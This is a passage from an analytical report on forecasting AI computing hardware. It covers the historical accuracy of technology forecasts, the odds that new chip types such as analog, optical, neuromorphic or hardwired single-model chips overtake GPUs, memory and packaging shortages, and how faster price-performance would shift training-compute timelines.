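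Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used a stricter rule on 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. An event had to happen within 30% of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. Of the technology forecasts, 37% passed. Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion 16%, but all the expert forecasts except one came from a single 1964 study, which may just have been a bad one. Mullins could check only 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book and judged 38% of them successful, slightly below Albright's 45%.

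Under Mullins's rule, the roadmap's half-pitch forecast for 2016 could be off by up to four and a half years, so it would pass easily. The roadmap's forecast of 5.2 GHz for 2005 would fail by well over a decade.

### Were rates easier to forecast than winners?

None of these reviews separates rates from winning designs, so the comparison has to rely on individual cases. The table also includes two forecasts from earlier in this report:

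| Target | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Roadmap, 2001: processor density in 2016 | 1.4 times too high |
| Rate | Roadmap, 2001: clock speed in 2007 | 1.8 times too high |
| Rate | Kurzweil, 1999: computing per dollar in 2009 | About right |
| Rate | Kurzweil, 1999: computing per dollar in 2019 | Nearly 40 times too high |
| Rate | Cotra, 2020: computing per dollar in 2025 | About right |
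| Rate | Superforecasters, 2022: computing per dollar in 2024 | About 6 times too low |
| Rate | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023: gain by late 2025 | Up to 1.3 times too low |
| Quantity | IDC, 2000: Itanium sales in 2004 | 20 times too high |
| Quantity | Su, June 2023: AI chip sales in 2025 | About 3 times too low |
| Type | Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005: GPUs extend their lead over CPUs | Right |
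| Type | Gelsinger, 2008: CUDA becomes a footnote | Wrong |
| Type | Intel, 2004: Itanium outsells Xeon | Wrong |

Forecasts of rates scored better than forecasts of winners, with five of the seven rate forecasts within a factor of two. But the scoring favors rate forecasts because it gives credit for being nearly right, which usually isn't possible when forecasting a winner. The forecasts have also been tested over different lengths of time, less than three years for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders and 15 years for the roadmap's density forecast.

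The list is also biased toward forecasts that people remember. People still write about Itanium because the forecast was so wrong and Intel spent so much. Hardly anyone remembers forecasts that the leader would stay the leader, though they were usually right. Someone who predicted every year from 2013 to 2023 that GPUs would still be the main chip for training neural networks two years later would have been right all 11 times. Price-performance grows in spurts, so a two-year forecast of its growth rate could easily have been less accurate. Over short periods, then, the leading type of chip may be easier to forecast than the rate of improvement, as one would expect after lock-in.

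The few cases that span a decade or more suggest that rates of improvement are easier to forecast than which type of chip will lead. Kurzweil's forecast for 2009 required only that some cheap chip reach a trillion calculations per second, so it came true even though CPUs fell far short. A forecast made in 1999 that CPUs would still be the best chips for neural networks in 2009 would have been wrong.

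## Could a new type of chip upset AI forecasts?

A prediction today that GPUs and similar matrix-multiplying chips will stay ahead could be wrong, as the same prediction about CPUs would have been in 1999. How much this should worry AI forecasters depends on how early they would see a new type of chip coming and how much it would change the amount of computing available.

### How much warning would there be?

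Hooker cites an estimate that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and another that hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years. The timeline for OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, fits the first estimate. OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024, and Tom's Hardware reports that deployment was due to begin in late 2026, about two and a half years later. OpenAI's own figure of nine months covers only the time from the initial design to tape-out, when designers send a finished design to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, put the time to tape-out at about 16 months because they count from the first hiring. After tape-out, the factory still had to make the first chips and engineers had to test them.

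The longer estimate fits past changes in manufacturing. In the late 1990s, researchers at Berkeley built early finFETs, transistors with a raised fin that leak less current. Intel put finFETs into production in 2011. Chips printed with extreme ultraviolet light reached phones in 2019, after more than 30 years of research.

Buyers also take time to adopt an unfamiliar chip. By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's Trainium2 offered more than four times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's H100 when it appeared in early 2024, although this compares Amazon's costs with Nvidia's prices. At the end of 2025, Trainium2 still made up only 2% of spending on AI chips. Nvidia's GB200, a new generation of a familiar GPU, took 47% of spending in its second quarter on sale. New types of chip therefore tend to give forecasters more warning than new generations of the leading type.

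The public may get less warning than the development time suggests, because companies can keep their plans quiet. OpenAI unveiled its Jalapeño chip only about six months before its planned deployment. First-generation chips usually lag behind the leaders, but Shan and colleagues found that, on several open models, this one beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. But OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

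### The odds of being overtaken

Farmer and Lafond show how to estimate the probability that one technology will be cheaper than another by a given date. Their random-walk method gives a bell curve for the logarithm of each technology's future cost. If the forecast errors are independent, the difference between the two logarithms also follows a bell curve, and its variance is the sum of the two variances.

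Suppose a newcomer costs $g$ times as much as the incumbent today. The logarithm of its cost falls by $a$ per year, and that of the incumbent's cost by $b$. The probability that the newcomer is cheaper after $\tau$ years is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{(a-b)\,\tau - \ln g}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{old}}^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one forecast. In Farmer and Lafond's example, solar panels start three times as expensive as a rival whose cost has no trend. Solar costs fall by about 10% a year, so the odds become even when $0.10\,\tau = \ln 3$, after 11 years.

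A new type of chip has a harder task, because the chips it competes with are also improving. The table assumes that computing per dollar grows by 49% a year for the incumbents, which is Epoch AI's current estimate. It also assumes that both technologies are as erratic as transistors, with 20 yearly changes of data and the carry-over of shocks that Farmer and Lafond found:

| Newcomer's cost per calculation today | Newcomer's yearly gain per dollar | Cheaper in 5 years | Cheaper in 10 years |
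|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the incumbent's | 100% | 63% | 85% |
| 10 times | 100% | 23% | 64% |
| 3 times | 49% | 16% | 27% |
| 10 times | 49% | 2% | 10% |

A new type of chip that starts ten times as expensive as existing chips and doubles its computing per dollar every year becomes more likely than not to overtake them after about eight years, so forecasters would have time to notice. The table probably overstates the chance of an upset, since new and old chips often come from the same factories and good or bad luck there affects both. It also ignores switching costs.

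The newcomer's rate of improvement is the hardest of these numbers to find, because a new technology has hardly any price history, but it can be estimated from patents. Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee (2021) sorted nearly all US patents into 1,757 technologies and measured how central each technology's patents were in the network of citations between patents. Among the roughly 30 technologies whose rates were already known, those with more central patents had improved faster, so the researchers used this relationship to estimate the rates of the rest. Their estimates run from about 2% to over 200% a year, with most below 25%.

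Central patents build on many other inventions and contribute to many more, so technologies with such patents plausibly benefit from progress elsewhere. But the method doesn't measure how far behind a newcomer starts, and it is less reliable for a technology with few patents. For new chips, it is mainly useful as a check on optimistic claims, such as a start-up's promise to double its performance every year, which is much faster than most technologies improve.

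### Computing with currents, light and noise

In 2020 Hooker listed analog, optical and neuromorphic computing among the riskier directions that would need sustained funding. Engineers have since run neural networks on all three, though mostly small ones.

Analog in-memory chips, such as Intel's ETANN, compute with electric currents inside the memory that holds a network's weights, which saves the energy of fetching them. In 2023 IBM researchers ran a speech-transcription network with 45 million weights on five such chips, with a somewhat higher error rate than ordinary software. Each chip achieved up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. Nvidia's B300 GPU reaches about 4 trillion at 8-bit precision, based on its specifications. IBM's chips were therefore up to about three times as efficient, but they ran a network thousands of times smaller than the largest language models.

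Analog circuits also make small errors, so engineers often retrain a network to tolerate them before moving it to the chip. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) aims to remove that step. *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026) addresses size by using layers of flash memory, the kind that stores photos on a phone, to fit 4.8 million weights into each square millimeter. At that density, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 17 chips of the largest size that standard equipment can print. This would make language models feasible on analog hardware, but the design is a building block and not yet a complete chip.

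Optical processors multiply by changing the brightness of light. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter reported that its processor ran an image-recognition network, a language model and a program that plays Atari games at close to full accuracy. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion per watt, compared with about 2 trillion per watt for the B300. Converting signals between light and electricity uses energy, which offsets some of the energy saved by computing with light. At present, light is more useful for carrying data between chips, which also benefits GPUs.

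Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain, usually by having artificial neurons send brief pulses only when there is something to signal. In 2025 researchers adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's Loihi 2. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as a comparable transformer on a small GPU and used half the energy. IBM got a more impressive result in 2024 with NorthPole, a chip that grew out of its neuromorphic research. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a model with 3 billion weights and produced each word in under a millisecond, about 47 times as fast as the most energy-efficient GPU in the comparison. But NorthPole uses ordinary low-precision multiplication instead of pulses and keeps the weights next to the arithmetic units, so it is more similar to Groq's chip than to a brain.

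Thermodynamic chips use the random electrical noise that other chips suppress. The circuits in Z1, a chip from the start-up Extropic, switch randomly between two states, and the system averages many readings to get a number. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) presents transformer-like models for Z1 and reports that they are over 100 times as energy-efficient as GPUs. Extropic writes that it studied how Z1 "could potentially be used" for these models, so the figure looks more like a projection than a measurement of a working system.

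Extropic also proposes splitting the work between Z1 and ordinary chips, so Amdahl's law limits the total energy savings. If the work left on ordinary chips uses half of the energy, making the rest 100 times as efficient cuts total energy use by only about 50%.

### Chips wired for a single model

The most striking measured results come from chips that can run only one model. The Toronto start-up Taalas built one such chip, HC1, with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, fixed in the silicon. HC1 needs no high-bandwidth memory because it has no weights to load. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that TSMC made the test chip on a 6-nanometer process, well behind the most advanced process.

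According to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026), HC1 produces 16,960 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on about 200 watts, 48 times the speed of Nvidia's GPUs. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) reports roughly ten times the speed for a tenth of the power. The two comparisons are probably based on different GPUs or software. Both seem to compare speed for a single user, and a GPU can serve many users at once, so the gap in total output is smaller.

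Fixing the weights in the chip also helps with only part of the computation. As a transformer writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier word and rereads them to produce each new one. These results differ for every conversation, so manufacturers can't build them into the chip.

A more obvious problem is that models go out of date. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so HC1's model was 19 months old when Taalas presented the chip in February 2026. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* reports that Taalas can turn a model into a chip design in two months. That shortens the wait, but the owner still has to replace the chip to get a new model. Model size is another limit, since a model with a trillion weights would take 125 chips at HC1's density.

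*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) argues for such chips anyway, on the grounds that companies typically use only one or a few models. It proposes putting the weights into the metal wiring above the transistors, where they can be packed much more densely. It predicts that the chip would be about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as GPUs, but this is an estimate for a design. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip that fixes only the model's architecture, meaning the sequence of calculations. The owner can load new weights, and needs a new chip only when the architecture changes.

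In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, according to AMD's announcement. The deal suggests that single-model chips may end up being sold alongside GPUs. They would suit stable, high-volume jobs such as transcribing calls, where a customer might be happy to use the same model for three years.

### What a better chip would add

Most of these chips can run models but not train them. They could make AI much cheaper to use without directly changing how much computing goes into the largest training runs. However, companies that moved their everyday work to these chips would free some GPUs for training.

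Training compute grows through higher spending and through more computing per dollar, which a better training chip would increase. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. Computing per dollar has recently grown 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, which roughly matches the estimated growth in training compute.

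Part of the extra cost comes from longer training, because a run that lasts twice as long uses up twice as much of the chips' working lives. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year. The remaining growth in cost is 2.5-fold, which represents the value of the chips in use at any one time:

$$2.5 \times 1.4 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2$$

On a logarithmic scale, spending on chips accounts for about 55% of the growth, price-performance for 24% and running time for 20%. The calculation leaves out the share of the chips' peak speed that is used. Epoch AI found that this share grew by about 10% a year among 22 models with data, although the uncertainty interval includes zero growth.

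Now suppose a new type of chip makes price-performance double twice as often, or a technical obstacle makes it double half as often, while everything else stays on trend:

| Growth of price-performance | Training compute per year | Increase after 5 years | Time to reach the trend's 5-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% a year (half the trend) | 4.3-fold | 1,400-fold | 5.7 years |
| 49% a year (trend) | 5.2-fold | 3,900-fold | 5 years |
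| 122% a year (double the trend) | 7.8-fold | 28,000-fold | 4 years |

After five years, training compute is 2.7 times lower than the trend in the first case and 7.3 times higher in the last. These differences are large, but they shift the date when compute reaches any given level by only about eight months to a year. That shift matters little to a forecaster who is already unsure by several years about when some AI ability will arrive.

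This conclusion depends on continued growth in spending. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that tripled every year for another five years, it would reach $12 trillion a year, more than a third of today's US economy. Training runs will probably stop getting longer even sooner, because a developer planning a very long run would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029.

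If spending and running time both stopped growing, only price-performance would still increase training compute. At the current trend in price-performance, training compute would rise 7.3-fold in five years. The same increase would take ten years at half that rate and two and a half years at double. A new type of chip therefore matters much more to forecasts for the late 2030s than to forecasts for 2030.

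### How far can chips improve?

An H100 that costs $30,000 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. Over a year, that comes to 10¹⁸ operations per dollar of the purchase price. Some economic models of AI assume that this figure can't exceed about 10²³, which is 100,000 times higher, or 16.6 doublings away. Closing that gap would take about 33 years at one doubling every two years, 28 years at Epoch AI's current rate, and about 42 years at the slower rate of one doubling every 2.5 years.

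The ceiling is a rough guess. If the true ceiling is ten times lower, the trend of doubling every two years would reach it about seven years sooner. Growth would probably slow before then, as the easier improvements ran out.

Energy may become a limit earlier. Researchers have estimated that ordinary silicon chips could reach at most about 4×10¹⁵ operations per joule. The B300 does roughly 1.3×10¹³ at 4-bit precision, so efficiency could improve by a factor of about 300, or just over eight doublings. If efficiency doubles every two years, it would reach that limit in less than 17 years.

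Even at the energy limit, electricity would be a large expense. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy enough electricity for 1.4×10²³ operations. A dollar of hardware at the price ceiling would perform 5×10²³ operations over five years, so the electricity would cost more than three times as much as the chips. That expense is the best long-term argument for optical or thermodynamic computing. A technology that offers little advantage over GPUs today could become valuable if its energy limit is higher than silicon's and silicon has nearly reached its own limit.

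### Shortages that affect most chips

In the short term, the supply of parts can matter more than the design of the processor. Logic wafers (the silicon that contains the processor), packaging and high-bandwidth memory have all been scarce since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC added packaging capacity, memory became the bottleneck, and in the second half of 2025 the same four companies used almost all of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

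By May 2026, all three major memory makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and lithography machines at SK hynix. The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

Memory made up 63% of component costs at the end of 2025, compared with 13% to 14% for logic, according to Epoch AI. If someone invented a processor that cost nothing to make but needed the same memory and packaging, component costs would fall by only about a seventh. Companies also couldn't build many more chips, because they would run out of memory first.

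This applies to Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as much as to Nvidia's GPUs, but not to every chip. HC1 and Groq's first chip need no high-bandwidth memory, so a memory shortage makes them more attractive. HC1 and IBM's analog chips use older manufacturing processes. That could also become an advantage, because Epoch AI expects the most advanced factories to become a more serious bottleneck as Nvidia's next generation moves to a 3-nanometer process.

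Data centers and their electricity supply also take time to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to construct. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. When a company can't get more power, a chip that does twice as much work per watt lets it do twice as much computing, even if the chip is expensive. Energy efficiency then becomes a better guide than price-performance to which chips will sell.

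These delays help forecasters because most of the memory lines and power plants that will operate in 2028 are under construction or on order in 2026. Their capacity sets an approximate upper limit on the number of conventional AI chips, whichever company designs them.

### Chips designed with AI

Past lead times and rates of improvement come from a period when people did nearly all the design work, but AI is starting to do some of it. OpenAI says its own models sped up parts of Jalapeño's design. In 2025 Google reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit, and that engineers had included the simplified circuit in an upcoming TPU. Futurum argues that AI agents are sharply reducing the cost of starting a new chip design.

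Cheaper design would make more specialized chips worthwhile. In the earlier break-even example, a $30 million design paid for itself after about 32,000 chips. If AI cut the design cost to $3 million, about 3,200 would be enough. Companies could then order chips for much smaller jobs, which would make it harder to predict which types will sell.

AI does less to shorten work other than design. Jalapeño took about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, then roughly another 14 to reach data centers. If AI had cut the first stage to four months, the project would still have taken about a year and a half. Making an advanced wafer takes several months, and new materials need physical experiments that simulation can't fully replace.

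AI's effect on the rate of improvement is less clear. Economists often assume that progress speeds up with more research effort and slows down as the easy ideas run out. AI could add a great deal of research effort. But engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, and past trends already include that help, so AI would have to contribute more than earlier design software did to raise the growth rate.

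If AI did double the rate, the last row of the table on training compute would apply, and better chips would also help developers train better AI to design the next ones. Forecasters can't use hindcasts on beer, chemicals and transistors to estimate how likely this is, so they will need evidence from the chips themselves. They would have a good reason to abandon the old trend if computing per dollar grew faster than 66% a year, the top of Epoch AI's current range, for several years and across more than one generation of chips.
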